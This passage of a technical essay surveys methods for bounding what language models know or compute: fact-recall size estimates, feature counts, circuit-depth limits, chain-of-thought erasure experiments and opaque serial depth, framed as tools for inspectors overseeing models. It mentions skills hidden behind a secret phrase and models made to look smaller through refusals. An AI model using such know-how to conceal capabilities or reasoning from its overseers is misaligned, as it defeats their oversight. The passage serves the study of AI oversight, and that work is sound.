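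A network may also know much less than its size permits. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models of the same size, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text with names and other identifying details anonymised. It reports that, at 1.7 billion weights, the model trained on ordinary text answered 34.7% of the questions in LAMA, a test of factual recall, without any reference text, while its anonymised counterpart answered 3.9%. Both models have the same storage limit, so the limit can't be used to distinguish them.

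How often a topic appears in the training data helps predict whether a model knows about it. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) studied recall of scholarly references and found that parameter count and topic frequency together explained about 60% of the variation among 16 models. Greater size improved recall of obscure topics more than recall of well-known ones. Li asked 140 models about 345 computer scientists and found the same general pattern, with many exceptions. On average, 7% of the models recognised a researcher with fewer than 100 citations, and 59% recognised one with more than 10,000. But 57% recognised one researcher with only 267 citations. Low frequency can make it likely that a model lacks an obscure fact, but this prediction is statistical and assumes ordinary training, so it is of little use for a model that someone has deliberately taught the fact.

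Asking the model directly doesn't settle the matter either. *Inside-Out* defines "hidden knowledge" as facts that a model's parameters encode but its outputs do not express. It tests for knowledge by checking whether a scoring method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, so a model could pass without ever stating the correct answer.

### Inferring size from knowledge

If a model recalls F bits of facts that it could neither look up nor work out, its weights must contain at least F bits. Li (not Allen-Zhu's co-author) uses this idea to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret.

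Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from well-known facts to the founding years of obscure museums and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li tried to exclude questions whose answers a model could work out by a rule. An audit then removed ambiguous questions, leaving 1,311. Li tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, and found that each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. This logarithmic fit accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

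Predictions for individual models are much rougher. When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the others, half of the estimates were wrong by a factor of 1.48 or more, and 14% were wrong by more than a factor of three. The 90% interval around an estimate extends a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Li estimates 4.7 trillion weights, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

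Li also tested mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative feed-forward blocks and send each token through only a few of them. The total number of weights predicted these models' scores better than the number each token uses (the active weights), with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This fits the counting argument, since different questions can draw on different blocks. *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a re-analysis of the first version of Li's work, cautions that part of the gap arises because the active counts all fall within a narrow range. In that version, the typical error was 1.49-fold using total weights and 1.69-fold using active weights. Allen-Zhu and Li provide cleaner evidence from their synthetic biographies. A network with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its weights at a time, but its storage capacity was just 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary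 network of the same total size.

The re-analysis also shows that estimates for closed-source models are fragile. Li's first version deducted points for wrong answers but did not let any tier's score fall below zero, which helped small models that guessed wildly. It also contained more than 100 questions that the re-analysis judged ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism, replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models", and removed the deduction from the current version.

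The method has problems beyond scoring. At roughly 10 bits per answer, all 1,311 answers contain about 13,000 bits, which would fit in fewer than 4,000 weights, so a perfect score alone proves almost nothing about size. The much larger estimates are valid only if the questions are a fair sample of everything the model knows, and they would not be if a developer trained on the published questions. A developer could also make a model look small by training it to refuse. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 892 billion weights for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than to shrinking models.

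*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) aims for a lower bound on a model's size instead of an estimate. Nikolić asked models to continue fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, on the grounds that every developer trains on them. He calibrated the method on 19 ordinary open models, then applied it to 16 open mixture-of-experts models. The bound held every time, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For one model with a trillion weights, the bound was only 111 billion. Nikolić excludes cases where developers deliberately hide what their models remember.

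Li's line estimates a model's number of weights from how much it recalls. An inspector who already has the weights could use it in reverse, to predict recall from size, but it would be a poor upper bound because it describes typical models and a bound has to cover the best one. Nemotron-70B, an openly available Nvidia model, recalled as much as the line predicts for a model with 490 billion weights, seven times its real size.

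### Counting features

A founding year takes 9 bits to store because it can't be predicted from other facts, but a skill can be a short rule that answers unlimited questions. The method of long multiplication fits on a page and gives the product of any two numbers. Bounding a skill requires knowing how many bits the network needs to store the method, and the number of answers it can give doesn't help.

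One approach is to count the operations that a network of a given size can carry out. A neuron is one unit in a feed-forward step and computes one of the numbers that pass between the step's two matrices. In research on network internals, a feature is a function that detects a particular property of the input. Adler and Shavit mention a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in images. Researchers found about 12 million features in that model and thought the full number was probably much higher.

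A network can have more features than neurons if it represents each feature as a pattern across many neurons, which is called superposition. This works when the patterns overlap little and only a few features are active at once. The number of nearly independent patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Adler and Shavit show that even a small network can therefore represent an enormous number of features, but that it cannot compute that many new ones from them.

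In their main example, a network takes m yes-or-no features and computes m′ new ones, each of which is on when two particular input features are both on. Each choice of pairs is a different task, and the weights have to specify which one the network performs. There are about (m²/2)^m′ possible lists of pairs, so an architecture that can handle all of them needs at least m′ × log₂(m²/2) bits of weights. With a million inputs and a million outputs, this is about 39 million bits, or 2.4 million 16-bit weights. If those weights form one square matrix, it must connect at least about 1,560 neurons to 1,560 others.

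In general, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features in these tasks. Adler and Shavit prove similar limits for networks that make some errors. They also construct networks that nearly reach the limit when few input features are active at once, so the limit can't be much lower for these tasks.

The proof is another counting argument, with the same weakness as the argument about random digits. It shows that some lists of pairs need many weights, but a list with a simple pattern may need very few. For example, if each output combines an input with the next input, a single sentence describes the whole list. The expression n²/log n also leaves out a constant factor, which depends on the precision of the weights and the network's layout. For 10,000 neurons it gives about 7.5 million, but the actual limit could be several times higher or lower.

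A larger problem is that nobody knows how many features a network needs for a practical skill such as finding flaws in software. A chain of thought also lets the network reuse the same features on new text, so a limit on the number of features does not limit the length of the calculation.

### The shortest program for a task

The minimum size that a skill requires is closely related to the length of the shortest program that can perform it. The length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols is called the string's Kolmogorov complexity, and no program can calculate it for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose shortest program is longer than a billion bits. But the second program would itself be much shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Morris and colleagues faced this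 obstacle when they defined memorisation in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, and they estimated it from the probabilities that models assign to text.

The hard part of showing that a task needs a program of a given length is ruling out every shorter one. This is possible in principle when running time is limited, as it is in a forward pass, because a computer can run every shorter program and stop each one at the time limit. But there are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits, too many to run, and any program with an interesting skill is likely to be far longer.

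A minimum network size for mathematical skill makes sense only if the questions are new to the network. For a fixed public test, the shortest solution may be a list of the answers. The 500 answers to MATH-500 would take about 10,000 bits at 20 bits each, so a very small network could score 100% without any mathematical ability.

Without a theoretical minimum for a skill, the best evidence is the smallest model anyone has built that has it. That model's size is an upper limit on the minimum, and the limit drops whenever someone builds a smaller one. For example, Kundu's edited version of Qwen3.5-0.8B scores 58% on MATH-500 with about 750 million weights, so that many are enough for that score, at least for a model trained on text of that kind. Nobody knows whether 75 million would be enough.

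### Skill per weight keeps rising

Developers have recently found ways to get more skill out of the same number of weights. The best-known attempt to measure this is the Densing Law, credited to Xiao and colleagues (2024) in the re-analysis of Li's work. They defined a model's capability density as the number of weights a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the model's actual number of weights. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Li uses 3.5 months and credits that figure to Huang and colleagues (2025).

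Taken literally, the law implies that the number of weights needed for a given score falls tenfold in less than a year. Li illustrates it with a 7-billion-weight model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-weight model from 2023 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. But a tenfold drop over about three years means the number halves roughly every 11 months, far slower than the law implies. The re-analysis also criticises the original measurements on the grounds that Xiao and colleagues used a family of tiny in-house models as their reference and ignored other possible explanations, such as developers using more computing power to train small models.

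The direction of the trend is clearer than its speed. Li collected developers' published scores for open models and estimated the monthly rise among models of the same size.

| Test | What it mainly tests | Open models | Gain per month at a fixed size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science reasoning | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions with more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
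| MMLU | broad exam knowledge | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's own questions | recall of obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

At a gain of 1.99 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a new model with 33 billion weights would score about 24 points higher than one of the same size released a year earlier. These are the developers' own figures for small samples of models, and some models may have seen the questions during training. Even so, anyone who estimated the minimum size for this kind of reasoning from the best small models of 2024 would have had to lower the estimate repeatedly.

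Models of a fixed size have barely improved at factual recall. Li estimates a gain of 0.13 points a month across models released between September 2023 and June 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.33, which includes zero. If the Densing Law applied to these questions, the gain would be about 1.29 points a month. The first version of this finding held up in every test in the re-analysis, including one that compared models only with others from the same developer. The re-analysis disagrees with Li's claim to have "falsified" the Densing Law, because the law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts.

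The difference makes sense if a model needs to store each obscure fact separately but can learn a more compact method for solving a problem. A limit on how many facts a model of a given size can recall may therefore stay useful for years, whereas a claim that it is too small to have a particular skill could be disproved by the next small model.

But the flat trend does not show that models have reached the storage limit. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of a network's training tokens came from useless text, the network stored 20 times less useful knowledge, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times. Putting a special token at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two. Developers might therefore fit more facts into a small model by choosing and labelling its data better. Extra thinking time seems to help less. Li tested 30 models with and without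 it and found that it raised the average score by 2.3 points, with no benefit on the most obscure questions.

### Effective complexity

Many different settings of a network's weights can produce nearly the same behaviour, so the number of bits in the file may greatly overstate the information the network uses. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies such models, offers a way to measure the difference. Its key quantity is the share of all possible weight settings that give almost the same outputs as the trained network.

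Suppose a weight can lie anywhere between −8 and 8, and the network behaves the same as long as the weight stays within 0.5 of its trained value. The acceptable range is one-sixteenth of the total, so specifying the weight takes only log₂ 16 = 4 bits, even if the file uses 16 or 32. For a whole network, the description length is the logarithm of the ratio of the volume of all weight settings to the volume of those that behave the same. Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT* uses this quantity in place of program length. It proves that a learner's total prediction error is at most that of any good network it could find, plus that network's description length and a small tolerance.

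A reliable description length would tighten the storage limit. If a network's description length is K bits, the weight settings that behave like it take up a fraction 2^−K of the total volume. At most 2^K clearly different behaviours can each take up that much volume, so K can replace N × b in the counting argument. If K were 2 billion for a file of 16 billion bits, the network could store at most an eighth of what its size suggests.

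Nobody can yet calculate K reliably for a large model, and Goodfire lists how to estimate it in practice as an open problem. Researchers do use random sampling to estimate a related quantity, the learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance for changes in behaviour gets smaller. It measures average behaviour on data like the training data, so it can miss the difference between two settings when only one has a skill that appears after a secret phrase. Goodfire's version avoids this by requiring the outputs to match on every possible input, but checking this is about as hard as the original problem of testing a model on every prompt.

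Even an exact value of K would mainly improve the bound on stored knowledge. Goodfire suggests that a result linking networks' description lengths to the lengths of ordinary programs may hold in one direction, but probably not in the other for every architecture. Either way, the minimum length a skill requires would still be unknown. A network shown to use only 2 billion of its 16 billion bits would still have room for any skill whose shortest program is under 2 billion bits, and no one knows which skills those are.

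## Depth: what a network cannot compute in a single pass

A network with a billion weights can store almost any method that fits on a page, but it also needs enough sequential steps to carry the method out. If a calculation takes a thousand steps and each needs the result of the one before, a forward pass that can perform only a hundred steps in sequence cannot finish it. The number of layers may therefore limit what a network can compute in one pass in a way that the number of weights does not. Theoretical computer scientists have studied limits of this kind since the 1980s.

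### Circuits with a fixed depth

The basic model is the circuit, a collection of simple gates wired together without loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited hardware. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n.

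The parity problem asks whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. A circuit can solve it by combining the bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one bit remains. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 bits and 20 for a million. The depth grows logarithmically with n, and the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve at this rate make up the class NC1.

Now suppose a gate can take any number of inputs, but the depth must stay the same at every input length n, and the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. With AND, OR and NOT gates, these rules define the class AC0. Adding majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, gives the larger class TC0. With some extra constant 0s or 1s as inputs, a majority gate can test whether the original input has at least k ones, and n of these tests in parallel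 give the exact number of 1s. A few more gates can then check whether that number is odd, so parity is in TC0. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that parity is not in AC0.

### Turning a forward pass into a circuit

To treat a transformer as a circuit, we have to choose how many bits to use for each number in its calculations. The usual choice for a prompt of n tokens is about log₂ n, which is 10 bits for 1,024 tokens and 20 bits for a million. With fewer bits, an average over n positions would be too coarse to show that a single token had changed.

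The conversion handles each operation separately. Two numbers of log₂ n bits each have only n² possible combinations, so a circuit can contain the entire multiplication table. One AND gate detects each combination, and an OR gate for each bit of the answer takes input from the AND gates whose combinations make that bit 1. The same method works for any other operation on one or two numbers, such as setting negative values to zero. Long sums need majority gates. To add n numbers, the circuit counts the 1s in each binary column and then combines the counts, which takes a fixed number of steps. The circuit processes all positions in the prompt in parallel, so each layer of the network becomes a circuit of some fixed depth c, and L layers become a circuit of depth c × L. Because L stays the same when the prompt gets longer, the forward pass is in TC0.

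Kolaitis and Sengupta credit this result to Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), among others. The result holds for any weight values because the weights appear in the circuit only as constants.

The limit is tighter if the number of bits stays fixed while the prompt grows. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a forward pass is then in AC0, so the network cannot even decide parity on long enough inputs. Their proof assumes that the hardware rounds after every addition, as real processors do. Adding up a long list is then like running a machine with a fixed number of states, where the state is the current total. Adding the same number to two totals never reverses their order, and they also proved that any machine with this property has an AC0 circuit.

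When the precision of the numbers grows with the prompt, their proof covers only fixed-point arithmetic, in which the decimal point stays in one place. Real networks use floating-point arithmetic, in which the total depends on the order of the additions. Li and colleagues left open whether the TC0 limit still holds in that case. Earlier proofs avoided the problem by assuming that the hardware adds exactly and rounds once at the end.

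A real network has one precision and one maximum prompt length, so its precision can be described either as fixed or as logarithmic in prompt length. Sixteen bits, for example, is a constant and also log₂ of 65,536. The choice matters because parity is impossible under the fixed-precision description but easy under the logarithmic one. He et al. trained small transformers to decide the parity of 8 to 256 bits in a single pass, and 15 of 18 training runs reached at least 99.7% accuracy. TC0 is therefore the safer basis for an upper bound at ordinary prompt lengths.

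### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues use the TC0 result to bound accuracy. They consider any procedure that runs a transformer a fixed number of times, perhaps with some simple processing in between. Their main lemma is that the whole procedure is still a shallow circuit. Each run is a circuit of fixed depth, so connecting a fixed number of them end to end gives a circuit whose total depth is also fixed. A shallow circuit can also choose a token at random, by comparing a random number with the running totals of the token probabilities. The lemma holds whether the runs pass tokens or hidden vectors to each other. A program that sends the vectors through the same layers fifty times therefore stays in TC0, provided the number of repeats doesn't grow with the input.

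Li and colleagues show that a transformer stays in the class even when it writes a chain of thought, as long as the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A circuit can try every possible chain in parallel and keep the one that the network would have written. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a chain of log₂ n tokens, there are only n chains to try. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a chain of ten tokens has about 10^47 possibilities. Nobody could build a circuit that large, but it still counts as shallow in the theory. The class therefore includes circuits far more powerful than any real transformer, and limits based on it allow more than a real transformer can compute.

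To define a task's ceiling exactly, He and colleagues fix a depth d and a size exponent s, and consider every circuit with depth at most d and at most n^s gates, including circuits that use random bits. Then:

*ceiling(n, d, s) = the highest probability, over all such circuits, of giving the correct answer to a random input of length n.*

Researchers have to fix the depth d and size s before looking for the best circuit. Without these limits, the ceiling on accuracy would always be 1, because a large enough circuit could store the answer to every possible input of a given length.

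The lemma implies that a procedure with a fixed number of passes can't exceed the ceiling for its own d and s. The necessity theorem of He and colleagues extends this to reasoning models. Suppose a model writes a long chain of thought, and an experimenter replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as a row of filler tokens or the question repeated, then makes the model answer immediately. The model made thousands of passes to write the original chain, but the answer doesn't depend on any of them. The answer has the same probabilities as if the experimenter had written the filler and run the model once, so its accuracy is at most the ceiling.

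### Multiplying elements of A5

An upper bound is useful only if someone can calculate it. The best example so far uses the group A5, whose 60 elements are the rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. If five cups start in the order ABCDE, one element moves the first cup to third place and shifts the second and third cups forward, which gives BCADE. Another does the same to the last three cups. Applying the first and then the second gives BCDEA, while the opposite order gives BDAEC. The task is to read a sequence of n randomly chosen elements and name the single element that has the same effect.

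With a chain of thought this is easy. The model writes down the arrangement after each move, so each step needs only the previous arrangement and the next move. Without one, it has to combine all n moves in a single pass.

A shallow circuit can sometimes compute the product even when the order of the moves matters. In the group Z60, the numbers added modulo 60, order is irrelevant and a shallow circuit can just count how often each number appears. Order does matter in A4 × Z5, which also has 60 elements, but this group has a shallow circuit too, so its ceiling is 1. For S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, a shallow circuit can solve part of the problem. It can count the moves that take an odd number of swaps, which shows whether the product is odd or even and rules out half of the possible answers. The ceiling for S5 is therefore 1 in 60, rather than the 1 in 120 that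 guessing would give.

A5 has no shortcut of this sort, provided that TC0 and NC1 are different classes. He and colleagues prove that no shallow circuit can then do better than guessing on random sequences. Their proof disguises a difficult sequence as a random one. Given any moves g₁ to gₙ, they choose random elements h₀ to hₙ and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. The disguised sequence is completely random, but neighbouring h's cancel when it is multiplied out, so anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover the original answer from the disguised one. If a shallow circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random sequences, a larger shallow circuit could run it on many disguised copies of one difficult sequence in parallel and work out the right answer from a tally of the results. The larger circuit would then solve every sequence, which is impossible if the two classes differ.

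### Erasing the chain

He and colleagues tested the prediction on small transformers that they trained from scratch. Networks trained to write every intermediate arrangement solved every random A5 sequence of up to 128 moves. When the experimenters replaced this chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Networks trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers also depended on their chains, scoring 71% to 80% with them and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

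Other networks learned to answer in a single pass. To give them the best chance, the training supplied the correct intermediate arrangement at every position. Two-layer networks could follow about 8 moves, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110, even when the sequence was longer.

These results agree with the theory, but some of the same networks also failed at tasks that their depth allows. On A4 × Z5, whose ceiling is 100%, the single-pass networks reached only 25% on sequences of 128. They had found the part of the answer that needs only counting and guessed the rest. Networks trained on the final answer alone, without the intermediate ones, did no better than guessing on any group and could not even add eight numbers modulo 60. Four-layer networks trained to write every second arrangement also failed completely on sequences of 16, although networks of that depth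 can follow about 30 moves without a chain. In each case training failed to find weights that work, so the scores don't measure what the architecture can do.

The same doubt applies to the tests on existing models. He and colleagues described the A5 task in words to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which had 4 to 32 billion weights, and included the relevant parts of the multiplication table in the prompt. The largest model solved 62% of four-move sequences with a chain of thought, and no model scored above 3% without one. But four moves require only four lookups in a row, which should be easy for a network with dozens of layers. Accuracy also fell to the guessing rate on Z60 and A4 × Z5, although He and colleagues had expected the models to keep their accuracy on those two groups. Evidently these models have learned to work through such problems step by step in their chains and don't use the shortcuts.

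On the mathematics problems, erasing the reasoning chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 0.52 to 0.82. The models still scored between 0.13 and 0.33 on MATH-500, with the largest model scoring highest. He and colleagues treat this remaining accuracy as the part of the test that a model can solve without sequential work. If so, it is a lower bound on what the model can solve that way, because another shallow method could score higher.

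The definition of a ceiling doesn't strictly apply to MATH-500, because a shallow circuit could store its answers. A meaningful ceiling would need an endless supply of new competition problems of increasing length, and He et al. don't define one.

### What is proved and what is assumed

Several parts of the argument need no unproven assumption. A forward pass is in AC0 or TC0 under the stated rules for arithmetic, a fixed number of passes remains shallow, and erasing the chain brings accuracy down to the ceiling or below. The ceiling for parity is also proved when precision is fixed, and it approaches 50% as the input grows.

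The upper bound for A5 depends on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. He and colleagues use a slightly stronger form, in which shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently long input length. Under the usual form, the circuits need only fail at infinitely many lengths, so a network could still succeed at some long lengths.

Mathematicians are very far from proving either form. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This leaves little room for unconditional results about transformers, because Li and colleagues also proved, conversely, that transformers of fixed depth can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors may get wider as the input grows. A proof that such transformers cannot do some polynomial-time task would therefore also settle the question about TC0.

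The methods that work against AC0 fail here. Mathematicians prove that AC0 circuits can't compute parity by setting most of the inputs at random. A single 0 decides an AND gate and a single 1 decides an OR gate, so most large gates become constant and the circuit collapses. Symmetric gates, such as majority and parity gates, have outputs that depend only on how many of their inputs are 1. They can stay undecided for much longer, and a parity gate stays undecided until its last input is set. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) reviews what is known about circuits of symmetric gates. For one simple function, these circuits need a number of gates roughly proportional to n. No useful limit was known for depth-three circuits with a number of wires proportional to n.

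A limit proportional to the input length n is far too weak to usefully bound what GPT-2 can compute. The model's longest prompt, 1,024 tokens, contains about 16,000 bits, so such a limit would exclude only circuits with up to roughly tens of thousands of gates. One pass over that prompt takes about 87 billion multiplications, because the model's layers hold about 85 million weights and each is used at every position.

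Chen and colleagues did prove the first unconditional limit for language models with more than one layer. Their task is a series of L lookups. The prompt contains L tables followed by a short query, with the table for the last lookup first. The query and a starting value select an entry in the first table to be used, that entry helps to select one in the next table, and so on. In a language model, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the tables cannot prepare for a query they haven't seen, and the last token has to do the lookups one after another. Chen and colleagues prove that L layers are too few unless the network is wide, while L + 1 layers are enough even for a narrow one. Their proof depends on the rule that tokens can't look ahead. For transformers without that rule, they show that a comparable limit on 18 layers would imply new limits on depth-three circuits, which would be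 a breakthrough in its own right. (This holds for a version of the transformer whose weights may differ from one position to another.)

The theorem covers only networks that are very narrow relative to the length of the prompt. It applies when the number of attention heads per layer, times the length of the vectors each head uses, times the bits per number, is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the prompt length in tokens and L is the number of layers. For GPT-2 this product is 768 × 32, or 24,576. A two-layer network with the same product would need a prompt of about 10^1,124 tokens for the theorem to apply. With all twelve of GPT-2's layers, the required number of tokens has more than a quadrillion digits.

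### Long inputs and real prompts

The A5 ceiling has a similar gap, although the statement looks stronger. For any depth d, size exponent s and power k, the ceiling is at most 1/60 + n^(−k) once n is large enough. The threshold for n depends on d, s and k, and a network with a hundred layers corresponds to a circuit with a depth of at least several hundred.

For A5, a simple construction shows that the length must be enormous. In the first layer, each position reads the move just before it and combines the two, so it holds the product of the last two moves. In the second layer, each position reads from two places back and gets the product of the last four. Each further layer doubles the span. The network only needs each position to be able to read from the right earlier one, and a feed-forward step large enough for the 60 × 60 multiplication table.

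| Layers | Moves that trained single-pass networks followed | Moves covered by doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 4 |
| 4 | about 30 | 16 |
| 8 | about 110 | 256 |
| 12 | not tested | 4,096 |
| 100 | not tested | about 10^30 |

The trained networks with two and four layers beat the doubling method, presumably because they combined more than two moves at a time, while those with eight layers fell short. Using the doubling method, a suitably wide network with GPT-2's twelve layers could solve A5 for sequences four times the maximum length of GPT-2's prompts. One with a hundred layers could handle about 10^30 moves, which is longer than any text that will ever exist. The theorem is still true, because even longer sequences would defeat the method. But it gives an inspector no reason to think a hundred-layer network will fail on a sequence of 50 or even 50,000 moves.

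The unconditional bound for parity has the same problem. He and colleagues quote it as 1/2 + 2^(−κn/(log s)^(d−1)), where s is now the number of gates, d is the depth and κ is an unspecified constant. If κ = 1, then for a billion gates and a depth of 10 the bound is at least 1, and so excludes nothing, until n reaches about 20 trillion bits. A circuit for a real transformer would be deeper and larger, which would raise that length further.

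Results about unlimited growth do not establish what a finite network can do with a finite prompt. Replacing "fixed depth" with a specific number of steps avoids this problem, and the opaque serial depth that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate is such a number. Someone would still have to prove how many steps the task needs.

### Why nobody knows the ceiling for writing an exploit

An exploit is code or input that uses a software flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. Evaluators want to know whether a model can write one, but the task lacks the features that made A5 tractable.

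An upper bound requires a rule that generates random problems of every length, each with a definite correct answer. Real software isn't generated this way. If the target is a single program, a working exploit is a fixed string that a circuit can store. A flaw also usually has many working exploits, and a circuit succeeds if it finds any one of them.

Programs can be designed to be hard to analyse. For example, a program could apply a long list of A5 moves to some data and contain a flaw that an attacker can reach only if this produces a particular arrangement. Deciding whether the flaw is reachable then requires multiplying the moves together. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no shallow circuit can decide this correctly for every such program. But an attacker doesn't need to succeed on every program, and the ones worth attacking were not designed to be hard for shallow circuits.

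He and colleagues give an example of how much the choice of problems matters. Suppose that nearly all A5 sequences in a task contain at most three moves that change the cups' positions. A shallow circuit can pick out those moves and multiply them, so the ceiling is nearly 1, even though the group is the same and every shallow circuit still fails on some sequences. Nobody knows whether typical software flaws are like the random sequences or like the ones with at most three such moves.

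An upper bound would also have to rule out every shortcut. The sign of a rearrangement is an easy shortcut to spot in S5, while the circuit for A4 × Z5 is harder to find. Shortcuts for finding flaws in code could range from a familiar function name to a pattern no programmer has noticed. Each newly discovered shortcut shows that the network's limit is higher than previously known, but failing to find more doesn't show that none exist.

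Finally, an exploit is more than one token long. A model that writes 500 tokens of code makes 500 passes, and each pass can build on the code so far. As He and colleagues point out, when the length of an answer grows with the problem, its tokens count as sequential steps, like those in a chain of thought. The single-pass limit could apply at most to a short judgement, such as whether a given function contains a flaw. Even for that question, no one has proved a ceiling below 1 on the kind of code people actually write.

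## Calculated depth limits for real models, set against measured performance

The theorems about shallow circuits apply only to inputs far longer than any real prompt, so an inspector of a particular model needs a specific number of steps for that model. Opaque serial depth, a measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026, gives one.

### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a network as a circuit whose wires carry fixed-precision numbers instead of single bits. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number, such as setting negative values to zero. Each gate counts as one step. Multiplying a thousand pairs of numbers takes one step because the gates can all work at once. Adding a thousand numbers takes ten because the gates combine them in pairs, as in the parity circuit. The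 depth of a network is the number of gates on the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Like the definition of a task's ceiling, this one limits the circuit's size to exclude lookup tables.

The opaque depth is the length of the longest path through a model's calculation from one point that people can read to another, with no readable point in between. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens of the prompt and the output. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens therefore adds almost nothing to the opaque depth, since every token is readable. The longest path is in the single pass that produces the last token, because that pass has the longest input.

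The algorithm works backwards from each marked point, following every operation to the operations that feed it, and stops when it reaches another marked point. The depth at an operation is its own number of steps plus the largest depth among its inputs. The algorithm returns the largest depth in the network.

The paper's worked example is a network that takes in one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four neurons each, and outputs one number. In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero, which takes 2 steps. In the second layer, each neuron multiplies four incoming numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and sets negative results to zero (1 step), which takes 4 steps. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds the products, which takes 3 steps. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With eight neurons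 per layer, each of the two sums would need one more step, so the depth would be 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons to the original network would raise its depth from 9 to 13.

### The Gemma 3 models

The same count works for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the four models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, a token can draw only on the most recent 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. The other four layers cover the whole prompt and take 181 steps each at the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Looking up the input tokens, applying a final normalisation and scoring the possible next tokens add 48 steps. The total is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490 steps.

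| Model | Layers | Depth calculated by hand | Depth calculated by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

These figures are for each model's longest prompt, but prompt length has little effect on them. Doubling the prompt adds only 8 steps to the 1B model's total. The largest of the four models has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

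All the figures are upper bounds on depth, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the steps of one circuit for each model and a shallower one may exist. Their program takes seconds instead of the hours needed to calculate by hand, but its totals are about 28% higher because it misses some ways to reduce the depth. For instance, it may count adding a constant as a separate step when the constant could be included in the previous sum.

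Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculated a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B. Their gates may compute any function of two 32-bit values. Gemma's numbers have only 16 bits, so two fit into one value, and the first gate in a sum can add four numbers instead of two. A gate can also do a multiplication and an addition together. The three totals for the model, 1,954, 4,490 and 5,728, are all valid upper bounds under their own rules, so the depths of different models are comparable only when calculated under the same rules. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, after putting equal effort into lowering the calculated depth of both.

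None of these calculations uses the trained values of the weights, so the bounds apply to the architecture whatever its weights are. Particular values could allow a shallower circuit. For example, a layer whose weights were all zero would contribute nothing, but the calculations don't account for such cases.

The number of weights is a poor guide to depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion weights, of which each token uses 11 billion. They conclude that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones, although their example also had only 28 layers and a 512-token prompt. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order for the newer Gemma 4 family, using the same program. The mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion weights had a depth of 21,235, compared with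 13,750 for the ordinary model with 31 billion.

### Which points people can read

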